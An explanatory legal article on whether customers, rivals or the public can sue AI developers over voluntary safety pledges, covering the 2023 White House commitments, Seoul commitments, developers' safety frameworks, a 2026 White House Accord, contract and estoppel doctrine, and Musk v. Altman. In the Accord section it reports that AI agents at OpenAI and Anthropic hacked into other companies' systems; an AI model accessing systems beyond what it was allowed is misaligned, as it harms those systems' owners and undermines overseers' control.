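# Can lawsuits enforce AI developers' voluntary safety commitments?

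## What have AI developers promised, and how firmly?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made many public promises about safety since 2023. They have promised to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, to protect the files that hold a trained model, to hire outside auditors and, in a few cases, to stop work if their safeguards fell behind. Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, or pledges, which are public promises about safety that no statute required when the developer made them. Whether a customer, an investor or an injured stranger can sue a developer over a broken pledge depends first on what the developer promised, and then on several branches of law.

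Developers' promises vary in how firmly they are worded. Some name a definite act that an outsider could check, such as appointing a committee. Others state an intention ("we aim to"), and others only describe a good outcome without committing to any particular step. It also matters whether the company has kept the power to change the promise on its own, because even a very definite promise may help a plaintiff little if the company could withdraw it shortly before it applied.

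### The White House commitments of 2023

The first large set of commitments came in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight with the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September. Apple followed in July 2024, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

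The signatories promised to red-team their models (attack them deliberately to find flaws), both in-house and with outsiders. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The other four commitments, which concern public trust, are to mark AI-generated audio and images, report what models can do and where they fail, research harms to society, and use AI to address large social problems.

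The commitment to reward people who report flaws is definite, since a company either has a bounty programme or does not. The commitment on marking content is vaguer in places. Companies undertook to work with standards bodies "as appropriate towards developing a technical framework", and a company could plausibly claim to have done that by sending someone to a few meetings. The commitment on societal research is an aspiration. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, quotes a passage from it in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", to advancing privacy and to protecting children, without naming any step that would count as doing so.

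The commitments are also limited in scope and time. The July text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", then GPT-4, Claude 2 and their contemporaries. Read literally, this wording let a signatory release a new model outside the commitments if it was no more powerful than GPT-4. In September the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody rescinded the companies' commitments.

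### Did the companies do what they promised in 2023?

In 2025, Wang and colleagues assessed whether the 16 signatories had kept the eight commitments. The commitments contain no test for when a company has done enough, so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They gathered what each company had itself published up to 31 December 2024, supplementing their own reading with a language-model search. A company earned a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed the disagreements.

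OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, the last to sign, scored 13.3%. The average was about 53%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the September group averaged 44.6%. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers attributed the gap to the commitments being a better fit for the first group's business practices.

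The score for marking AI-generated content was 92.2%, but many of the companies make no audio or image models and so passed automatically. The eight that do make them scored 83.9%. Protecting model weights had the lowest score, with eleven companies at zero and none receiving full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the company scores they describe average 17%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because of agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

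The study measures disclosure at least as much as conduct. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence of what they did. A company with excellent security that kept its measures secret, for good reason, would score zero on model weights. Some scores could also be too high, because the researchers gave credit for a step in the right direction even where a company's other conduct cut against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. So a plaintiff could not use the eleven zeros to prove eleven broken promises and would need the companies' internal records.

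The disagreement between the two scorers probably matters more to a court than the rankings. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. Since about half the scores awarded a point, two people guessing at random would have agreed roughly half the time, so the scorers' agreement was better than chance but moderate. The researchers name ambiguous wording as a core source of the differences. If two people who helped build the rubric disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, a company accused of breaking one of these commitments should have little trouble finding a reading under which it complied.

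### Seoul and the developers' own frameworks

The next round of promises was more specific. In May 2024, at a summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Some were from outside the United States, such as Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu in China. Each company promised a definite act, which was to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties specified safeguards to specified levels of dangerous capability.

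The signatories went further, each promising to set thresholds at which a model's risk would become intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Taken alone, that is about as strong a promise as technology companies make. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them, so the force of the Seoul promise depends on a second document that the company writes.

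Three of those documents already existed when the companies met in Seoul. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. In the original version, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build more capable models exceeded its ability to apply the safeguards for their level. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the April 2025 version, a model that reaches "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, defines Critical Capability Levels at which a model could cause severe harm without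 further precautions. Google DeepMind called the first version exploratory and expected it to change considerably, so much of it is closer to a statement of intention than a commitment to a definite act.

All three companies kept the power to rewrite their own frameworks. At Anthropic, the board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. No user, customer or government had to consent. OpenAI said in its April 2025 version that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

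Anthropic used its power to revise its policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect from 24 February, was a comprehensive rewrite around two kinds of document, Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, and it dropped the pledge to pause. The old condition for a pause depended only on how Anthropic's own models measured against its own safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only give the lead to a careless one, though this argument was just as available in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge without that exception.

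The rewrite makes the date of Anthropic's conduct important to a plaintiff. Someone suing over conduct in 2025 can cite the pause pledge as it then stood. Someone suing over conduct in the summer of 2026 probably cannot, unless she acted on the old pledge before Anthropic withdrew it and can show that she lost something by doing so.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signing came after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft, which had signed in 2023, did not sign this time, although its chief executive attended the meeting. *Trump's AI "constitution"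 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed but told reporters that the pact was only "a start".

The signatories agreed to what they call four layers of controls and audits, which the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. Each company is to "implement robust internal controls" over its models during training and deployment, assign an internal team to check those controls, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and "designate an independent committee of the board of directors" to receive the reports. The signatories add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it.

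Most of this is firmer than the language of 2023. A court can check whether a company has a board committee for the purpose or an external auditor, whereas "robust" is a matter of opinion. The clause most likely to cause argument is the one on hacking, under which the controls are to "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A plaintiff whose systems an AI agent had broken into would read that as a promise that the models would not do so. The company would answer that it promised only to put controls in place for that purpose, and the grammar of the sentence favors the company's reading.

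The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and said only that they would meet regularly to work out standards. The companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised them, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

The dates came later, when administration officials met the signatories on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported the White House's account of the outcome. In CNA's paraphrase, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. In the White House's own words, they also "committed to" having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, but used the weaker "will aim to" for holding the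 board committee's first review of compliance by the same date. A plaintiff who wanted to enforce one of these dates would first have to show that the company itself had made the promise.

### How a civil case runs

A plaintiff can sue over a pledge only if she has a cause of action, which is a legally recognised ground for suing, such as breach of contract or negligence. Each cause of action has elements that she must prove. If she relies on a statute, it must also give her a private right of action, which lets private persons, and not only officials, sue over violations of the statute.

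Suppose a business customer believes a developer skipped the outside testing it had promised. She files a complaint, which sets out the facts she alleges and her causes of action. The developer will usually respond by asking the judge to end the case early, on the ground that the complaint fails in law even if its facts are true. This request is called a motion to dismiss, or a demurrer in California's state courts. In ruling on it, the judge assumes that the developer did skip the tests. A ruling that lets the case continue means that the law might give the customer a remedy on those facts. The judge has not decided whether the tests took place, although news reports often treat such a ruling as a win on the merits.

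A customer whose case survives the motion gets discovery, in which each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. This stage may matter most for safety pledges, because the customer could obtain evidence that Wang and colleagues could not see, such as test logs and security records. After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge gives when no material fact is in real dispute. If both sides agree that nobody ran the tests and dispute only whether the promise was legally binding, the judge may be able to decide the case at this point. If witnesses contradict each other about what testing took place, the case goes to trial, where the customer normally has to show that her version is more likely true than not. The loser can appeal. Appeal courts decide questions of law afresh but mostly accept the trial court's findings of fact.

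Few cases go through every stage. Many settle, which leaves no ruling for the next plaintiff to use. A plaintiff who needs a quick decision, for example to stop a release, can ask at the outset for a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order to do something or stop doing it. To decide whether to grant one, the judge estimates who is likely to win. That estimate can turn out wrong, and a refusal does not end the case.

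The choice of court also matters. Federal courts hear claims under federal law, such as the securities statutes, and disputes between citizens of different states when more than $75,000 is at stake. Contract, negligence and most consumer-protection claims arise under state law. A federal judge hearing such a claim applies the state's law and, if the state's highest court has not settled a point, must predict how it would rule. Federal courts also require standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Some state courts are less strict about this. A trial judge's ruling may persuade other judges but does not bind them, while lower courts must follow the appeals courts above them.

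### What "voluntary" settles

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and the Hindustan Times described it as not legally enforceable. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* states more exactly that the Accord creates no new offence or penalty and gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model. That is correct about public enforcement of the Accord itself, but it leaves open whether a private person could sue a signatory under law that already existed.

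Whether a promise was voluntary doesn't determine whether a court will enforce it. A tenant signs a lease voluntarily and can still be sued for the rent, but someone who freely promises a friend a gift can usually change his mind without owing anything. Courts apply different tests depending on the cause of action. In contract cases, they ask whether the promisor got something in exchange. In consumer cases, they ask whether the statement was likely to mislead buyers, which is possible even if no law required the company to make it.

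A developer's lawyers will argue that a company which labels a document "voluntary", publishes it on a website and keeps the right to rewrite it has told readers that it is not taking on a legal duty. That is a serious argument in a contract case, because the court asks how a reasonable person would have understood the company's words. The argument is weaker where the company also invited people to rely on the promise. The signatories of the Accord say they want to build "trust with customers and the public", and the day after the signing Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the commitments "should give people more confidence" in the technology each lab is building.

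## Is a public safety pledge a contract?

A public safety pledge is usually not a contract on its own, but a developer can make it part of one by writing it into a customer agreement. Judges have had few chances to rule on AI safety pledges made to the public. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI included contract claims, but they concerned dealings among the company's founders. Privacy policies are the closest comparison, because companies also use them to make promises to anyone who visits their websites. Customers have sued over broken privacy policies for more than twenty years, and companies have won most of the contract claims.

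### The elements of a contract

To win a contract case, a plaintiff must normally prove that a contract existed, that she did her part, that the defendant broke it and that she suffered a loss as a result. With a pledge, the first of these is already hard to prove. For a contract to exist, one party must make an offer, another must accept it, and each must give something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. The terms must be definite enough for a judge to apply. The parties must also have meant to create a legal obligation, which courts judge by how a reasonable person would have understood their words and conduct.

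A company can make an offer to the whole world, so the need for an offer is less of an obstacle than it looks. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, an English case of 1893 that American law schools still teach, a company advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball as directed. It said it had put £1,000 in a bank to show it was serious. Mrs Carlill used the ball, caught influenza, sued and won the £100. She had accepted the offer by meeting its conditions. Lawyers call this a unilateral contract, because one side makes a promise and the other performs an act.

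A developer rarely asks readers of its safety pledge to do anything. If it promises to test its models for dangerous capabilities before release, readers have nothing to do that is equivalent to using the smoke ball in Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Co. A paying customer could argue that the developer used the pledge to invite her to subscribe, that she accepted by subscribing, and that her fee was consideration. But she has to connect the fee to the pledge. She paid the same price for chatbot access as customers who had never heard of the pledge, and the developer will say it sold her only that access. Her position improves if the developer printed the pledge on the sign-up page or advertised outside testing as a feature of the paid plan. Someone who read the pledge but never bought anything has given the developer nothing, so her contract claim probably fails.

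Some pledges are more definite than others, and a single pledge can contain both definite and vague terms. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies committed to limiting access to unreleased model weights "to those whose job function requires it". A judge could apply that term by comparing a list of the people with access against their job descriptions. In the same paragraph, the companies committed to keeping the weights in an "appropriately secure environment", and a judge would have to ask experts what is appropriate. Intent is a problem for the whole document because, as Wang and colleagues note, the companies stated that they "intend to follow" the commitments, and courts generally distinguish a statement of what someone intends to do from a promise to do it.

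### How courts have treated privacy policies

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, NASA asked Northwest Airlines for passenger records for research on airline security. Northwest handed over names, addresses, credit card numbers and itineraries without telling the passengers. It had told customers on its website that they were "in complete control" of their travel planning, including the use of the information they provided, and that it would give only "the relevant information" to a hotel, a car rental agency or an "other involved third party". Passengers sued, and in June 2004 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed their contract claim in *In re Northwest Airlines Privacy Litigation*.

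The judge started from what he called the usual rule, that "general statements of policy are not contractual" (Samson, *Edwin Dyer, et al. v. Northwest Airlines Corp., et al*). He thought Northwest had left itself free to decide which information was relevant and which third parties needed it. He also pointed out that the passengers claimed to have relied on the policy but did not claim to have read it, so in his view nobody had accepted an offer. *The value of privacy policies*, a 2004 article on the technology site LWN, quotes this part of the order and concludes that a company can use the "weasel words" in its own policy against its customers.

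Three months later, a federal judge in North Dakota dismissed a parallel suit, *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines Corporations* (Hovland, 2004). He ruled that broad statements of company policy do not generally create a contract, that no plaintiff claimed to have visited the website, and that none had described a loss. Companies' lawyers can cite the ruling, but it deserves less weight than its wording suggests because the judge heard only Northwest's side of the contract claim. The passengers had not answered the airline's arguments on that claim and had already tried to drop it.

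The Register (2004) immediately criticized the requirement that customers must have read the policy, warning that it threatened a long-established body of law on the enforceability of language on websites. The complaint has some merit, since courts regularly hold customers to terms they never read. But those customers have at least clicked a button or signed something. A person who has never seen a developer's safety framework has a harder time explaining how she accepted it.

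In 2005 a federal judge in New York was more generous to plaintiffs on this point. JetBlue had given more than five million passenger records to a defence contractor, despite promising customers not to share personal information with third parties. The passengers argued that a separate contract formed when they booked flights in reliance on the privacy policy. JetBlue replied that a customer could buy a ticket without ever opening the policy, which was linked at the bottom of the website. The judge was not persuaded by this reply. She read the passengers' claim of reliance as alleging that at least some of them had seen the policy, and she left the question of who had actually read it for a later stage.

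The passengers still lost because they could not show that the breach had cost them money. In *When Does a Privacy Policy Breach Support a Breach of Contract Claim?*, the law professor Goldman (2005) thought the judge had avoided a harder question. JetBlue probably could not have enforced the policy against customers who never had to agree to it, and the judge did not say whether those customers could still enforce it against JetBlue. Goldman thought the policy should bind the company at least as a marketing statement. A safety framework raises the same question, since a developer asks nobody to agree to it. The JetBlue ruling helps a plaintiff only a little here, because the judge was deciding a motion to dismiss and did not finally rule that a contract existed.

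Holland & Knight's *Passenger Privacy Rights and Airlines* reports that most courts in other airline cases also dismissed the passengers' contract claims and related claims, though on different legal grounds. Airlines had a defence that AI developers lack, because the federal statute that deregulated air travel displaces many state laws about airline services. The JetBlue judge held that this statute blocked the passengers' consumer-protection claims. Passengers therefore had more reason to rely on contract claims than a chatbot customer would.

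### When the promise is in the wrong document

Later disputes were more often about which documents made up the contract. Facebook users sued because the company tracked their browsing after they had logged out. Both sides agreed that Facebook's main terms were a contract, but those terms contained no promise about logged-out users, so the users relied on a separate data use policy and help pages. In 2020 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld the dismissal of the contract claim. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2020), the court reasoned that the wording of the data use policy would have supported a claim, but the policy was neither a contract in its own right nor properly incorporated into the terms.

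The same judges let the users' privacy claims go forward in *In re Facebook, Inc. Internet Tracking Litig.* (2020), relying partly on Facebook's own statements that it would not receive information from other websites once users had logged out. Those statements could not support a contract claim, but they could still help show what users reasonably expected. A safety pledge may therefore still be useful to a plaintiff whose contract claim has failed.

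Users had more success against Facebook in 2019, when a federal judge in San Francisco allowed a contract claim to proceed over the data that reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook had relied on its data policy as proof that users had consented to the sharing, so it could not easily argue that the same policy placed no duties on Facebook. The company later settled the whole case for $725 million, so no court decided whether it had broken a contract. Plaintiffs have less chance to show that an AI developer relied on its safety framework in the same way, because a developer doesn't usually need its users' consent to anything in the framework.

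A plaintiff who proves that a policy is a contract is also bound by the policy's definitions. Android users sued Google for collecting data about their use of other companies' apps. In *Marie Hammerling v. Google LLC* (2024), an unpublished ruling that does not bind later courts, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of all ten claims. Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Data Privacy Claims* (2024) explains that Google had defined its "services" to include Android, so a passage about apps that use Google's services disclosed the collection. The court refused to disregard the definition merely because it might surprise readers. A developer that defines "severe harm" or "Critical capability" narrowly could win in the same way.

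Delta Air Lines stated in its privacy policy that the policy was not a contract. After a data breach, a federal judge in California dismissed a customer's contract claim on that ground in 2019, but allowed the customer to refile. According to FBT Gibbons' *Do We Have a Contract?*, no court had previously relied on such a disclaimer. Manatt's *Court Holds Delta's Privacy Policy Isn't a Contract* adds that the judge also rejected the argument that the policy, the ticket and the contract of carriage formed one interconnected agreement. Any AI developer could add a similar disclaimer to its safety framework. The developer would lose some of the trust it published the framework to earn, but the disclaimer would probably defeat a contract claim.

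Users have also failed to enforce social media platforms' community standards as contracts. Meghan Murphy, a writer whom Twitter banned in 2018, argued that the company had promised not to apply rule changes retroactively. In 2021 a California appeals court rejected her claim, in part because Twitter's terms let it close an account for any reason or none. In a suit against Facebook by a user named Lloyd, the Ninth Circuit revived the contract claim for procedural reasons, but the trial judge dismissed it again. The judge's reason, quoted in *Facebook Defeats User's TOS Breach Claim* on Eric Goldman's blog, was that Lloyd had failed to identify any specific promise that Facebook broke.

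### Promissory estoppel

A plaintiff who gave nothing in exchange for a pledge can try promissory estoppel, which lets a court enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and was worse off as a result. The rule is usually stated as it appears in section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that is not a statute but that courts often follow. The developer must have made a promise that it should reasonably have expected to lead someone to act or refrain from acting. The promise must actually have had that effect, and enforcing it must be the only way to avoid injustice. California courts also require the promise to be clear and unambiguous.

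Suppose a software company picks one developer's model over a rival's because the developer has promised outside testing of every release. The company spends $300,000 building a medical product on the model. The developer then drops the testing, and the hospitals that ordered the product refuse to use it. The company can show that it relied on the promise and how much it lost. An ordinary subscriber who read about the testing and felt reassured would struggle to show either.

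The developer will argue that nobody can reasonably rely on a policy that the developer has openly reserved the right to change. This argument is strong against a customer who assumed the policy would stay the same for five years. It is weaker against one who bought access to a particular model while the policy was in force and then discovered that the developer had skipped the tests for that model.

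Courts have been more willing to enforce a promise to one person than a policy for everyone. When a former boyfriend posted fake profiles of Cecilia Barnes on Yahoo, a Yahoo executive promised her by telephone to take the matter personally to the department responsible. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230, the statute that shields websites from liability for other people's content, did not bar Barnes from suing over that promise. But the judges also remarked that a general monitoring policy would not create contract liability, and that Yahoo could avoid it by disclaiming any intention to be bound. An AI developer's safety framework is much closer to a general monitoring policy than to a promise made to one person.

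### Third-party beneficiaries

People who have no contract with a developer may still be able to enforce someone else's. Under section 302 of the Restatement, an outsider can enforce a contract as a third-party beneficiary if the parties intended the promise to benefit her. It isn't enough that she would gain from it. If a hospital's contract requires a developer to test a diagnostic model on children's records, a child whom the model misdiagnoses can at least argue that the parties wrote the clause for patients like her. But commercial contracts often exclude claims by outsiders, and courts generally respect those exclusions.

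The third-party beneficiary doctrine doesn't help enforce a public pledge standing alone, because it requires a contract between two other parties. The agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models come closer to meeting that requirement. But even if those agreements are contracts, courts are wary of letting citizens sue under a contract between a company and the government. Nearly every government contract is supposed to benefit the public in some way, and if that were enough, any citizen could sue any contractor. Section 313 of the Restatement therefore generally bars a member of the public from recovering consequential losses from the contractor unless the contract provides for it.

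### The Seoul promise as a test case

The strongest sentence in the 2024 Seoul commitments shows how these rules work together. The signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Suppose a signatory releases a model that its own staff believe has crossed one of these thresholds.

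It is hard to say who accepted this promise. The British and South Korean governments announced that the companies had agreed to the commitments, but took on no duties themselves. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is labelled "Guidance", which is only a website category but hardly suggests a contract. The two governments gave the companies a public forum and some good publicity. The governments might claim that they also held off from regulating, but nothing in the text presents the pledge as given in exchange for that, and a legislature could still regulate at any time.

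The other signatories have a somewhat better argument. Sixteen companies made the same promise on the same day, and an exchange of promises can be consideration. But the text doesn't say that the companies were exchanging promises. For example, it doesn't say that each company will hold back on condition that the others do. The companies also had good reason to avoid such language, because an agreement among competitors to keep products off the market could expose them to antitrust liability.

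If a court did find a contract, it would next have to identify the threshold. The signatories promised to set their own thresholds, "with input from trusted actors", so the judge would turn to the defendant's safety framework as it stood on the day of the release. They also said it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold, which helps the plaintiff argue that the thresholds are definite enough for a judge to apply. But the companies wrote that their approaches "may evolve", provided they explain the changes in public. A company that raised its threshold a week before the release and published its reasons could claim to have kept its promise.

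The wording also leaves room to dispute whether a company has breached the pledge. The companies committed to processes under which they continue only "if they assess" that the remaining risk is below the threshold, so the companies judge the risk themselves. Most American courts read a duty of good faith into every contract, and a developer could not honestly claim to have made that assessment if its staff had told management that the risk was too high, though it probably could if its staff disagreed among themselves. The ban on deployment applies only if mitigations "cannot be applied". Read literally, a company that could have applied adequate safeguards but didn't would not violate the ban, though a judge might find this reading too convenient for the company.

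Promissory estoppel avoids the questions of acceptance and consideration, but the plaintiff must show reliance. A user's complaint would be odd, because the developer released a product that she wanted to use. A government that postponed legislation can show that it held back but not that it lost money. The best plaintiff would be a rival signatory that kept its own model off the market for six months and lost customers to the company that did not. But that rival had made the same promise, so it was arguably holding back because of its own commitment. It would need evidence, such as board minutes, that it waited because it expected the others to wait. Without such evidence, a suit on the Seoul promise alone would very likely fail.

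### Terms of service

A customer who signs up for a chatbot enters a contract that the developer wrote. In its consumer terms of December 2024, OpenAI stated that the terms were its entire agreement with the user about its services. It offered the services "as is" and limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Anthropic's consumer terms of 2025 had a similar limit, based on six months of payments. In its general terms of May 2024 for American users, Google stated that it made no commitments about its services beyond its written warranty, the additional terms for particular services and whatever the law requires. Developers revise these documents often, so a plaintiff has to find the version that applied at the time of the events in her case.

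An entire-agreement clause is a serious obstacle for a customer who says the safety framework was part of what she bought, because she agreed in writing that it was not. She could still argue, like the JetBlue passengers, that the framework was a separate contract, but the developer would reply that the clause replaces any separate agreement on the same subject. Someone who never signed up is not bound by the clause, but has usually given the developer nothing in exchange for its promise.

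A promise is also harder to enforce when the company has reserved the right to change its terms. United Airlines withdrew some of the "lifetime" benefits that it had promised to passengers who flew a million miles. In *George Lagen v. United Continental Holdings*, Chief Judge Wood (2014) observed that a lifetime benefit "that can vanish in an instant" sounds like a contradiction. The passenger still lost, because he could not prove a separate contract for lifetime benefits and the loyalty programme's general rules allowed the airline to alter them. Most readers of a safety framework have done nothing comparable to the flying that earned him his status.

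### Negotiated contracts

A business or government department with enough bargaining power can solve most of these problems by writing the developer's safety framework into its contract. Both sides sign, the customer pays, and both clearly intend to create legal obligations. California courts treat a second document as part of a contract if the contract refers to it clearly, the other party's attention has been drawn to it, and it is easy to obtain. The Facebook users lost their contract claim because there was no such link.

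The drafting still matters, because a contract that refers to the developer's framework "as amended from time to time" lets the developer change its obligations by publishing a new version. The customer is better protected if the contract attaches a dated version and requires notice before any change. It should also specify remedies for breach, such as a refund or a right to leave without penalty, and give her access to test results, since otherwise she may never learn that the developer skipped the tests. Such a contract protects the customer who negotiated it but does little for others whom the same model might harm.

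### What a plaintiff could recover

Contract damages are meant to leave the plaintiff as well off financially as if the defendant had kept its promise. In the JetBlue case, the passengers' lawyer suggested that they had lost privacy, and the judge answered that contract law compensates only economic losses. The lawyer then suggested that they had lost the economic value of their data. The judge replied that the passengers had never expected JetBlue to pay them for it, and that the contractor would hardly have gone to each of them and offered money. Goldman found the result unsettling, because breaking a privacy promise so rarely costs customers money that companies could do it with little fear of a contract suit.

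If a developer skips the safety tests it promised and nothing goes wrong, its customers have run a risk but have no obvious loss. Their best claim is that they overpaid. Suppose a customer pays $240 a year for a subscription and can show, perhaps with survey evidence, that buyers would have paid only $200 for an untested model. Her loss is $40. A million such customers would have lost $40 million, which is enough to interest a law firm if they can sue together, but an arbitration clause may prevent that.

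Business customers can have larger losses, such as the cost of moving to another supplier. They can claim lost profits only if both sides could have foreseen them when the contract was made, and many commercial contracts exclude lost profits. Under promissory estoppel, section 90 lets a court limit the remedy "as justice requires", which often means repaying what the plaintiff spent in reliance on the promise. Goldman doubted that even that remedy would have given the JetBlue passengers meaningful damages. A plaintiff who proves a breach but no loss can often get nominal damages, typically a dollar, and a public ruling that the company broke its promise.

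Many people who care about safety pledges would prefer an order that makes the developer run the tests or withdraw the model. Courts grant such orders in contract cases when money would be inadequate and the duty is clear enough to enforce. A promise to give an auditor access by 1 March could meet that standard, while a promise to keep risks below an intolerable level would require a judge to supervise the developer's risk assessments. An advocacy group also needs a contract to enforce before it can ask for such an order. Nonprofit groups that sued five developers in late 2026 to stop work on the most advanced models relied on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

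## What did the courts decide about OpenAI's founding promises?

No court has decided whether OpenAI broke a promise to Elon Musk. In May 2026, Musk lost *Musk v. Altman*, his federal suit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, because he had sued too late. He had relied on the law of charitable trusts. If someone gives money to a charity for a stated purpose, the law may treat the money as a charitable trust, which the holder is legally bound to use for that purpose. This rule sometimes lets a donor enforce a promise that a customer could not.

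### What Musk gave and what the founders told him

Musk, Altman, Brockman and the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge who heard the case in Oakland, set out most of the history as undisputed in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The founders agreed that OpenAI's technology would benefit the public, that they would seek to make it open source (free for others to use and modify), and that OpenAI would not exist for anyone's private gain. They also agreed that "safety should be a first-class requirement".

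Musk gave about $38 million, at first mostly in payments of $5 million a quarter and later as rent for OpenAI's offices. By 2017 the founders were worried that building the systems they wanted would cost far more than donors would give. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, as its "cash cow", while the others appeared to favour a for-profit affiliate. In September 2017 he told them by email that he would stop funding OpenAI until they had made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent a similar assurance. That November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he could not say they were committed to it: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.)

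Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 but kept paying towards the rent until September 2020. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. OpenAI moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property to the subsidiary.

### The refusal of an injunction

Musk first sued in a California state court in early 2024, then withdrew that case and filed in federal court on 5 August 2024. He later asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit company. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025. She considered it a "toss-up" whether OpenAI had made legally binding promises, a remark she repeated that May in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025). An even chance of winning is generally not enough to halt a company's plans before trial. But she put part of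 the case on a fast track to trial, which suggests she did not think it was hopeless.

OpenAI completed a revised restructuring in October 2025 after reaching agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit.

### How the claims narrowed before trial

Musk's complaint ran to 107 pages and even accused OpenAI of racketeering. These are the claims that turned most directly on the founding promises:

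| Claim | Motion to dismiss (May 2025) | Summary judgment (January 2026) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express contract | Dismissed | – | No trial |
| Implied-in-fact contract | Survived | – | Musk dropped it in October 2025 |
| False advertising | Dismissed | – | No trial |
| Fraud and constructive fraud | Survived | Survived | Musk dropped them before trial |
| Breach of charitable trust | Survived | Survived | Too late |
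| Unjust enrichment of OpenAI | Survived | Survived | Too late |
| Microsoft's help with the breach of trust | Survived | Survived | Dismissed after the verdict |

Gonzalez Rogers rejected Musk's argument that emails from 2015 to 2019 added up to an express contract, which is one the parties have put into words. Both sides agreed that no single document was the contract. She let him argue instead for an implied-in-fact contract, which a court infers from how people behaved. Musk argued that he gave money, and the others took it, on the shared understanding that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. She later made him choose between this claim and one for unjust enrichment, which asks a defendant to return a benefit it unfairly kept. He chose unjust enrichment, so no court decided whether the evidence supported an implied contract.

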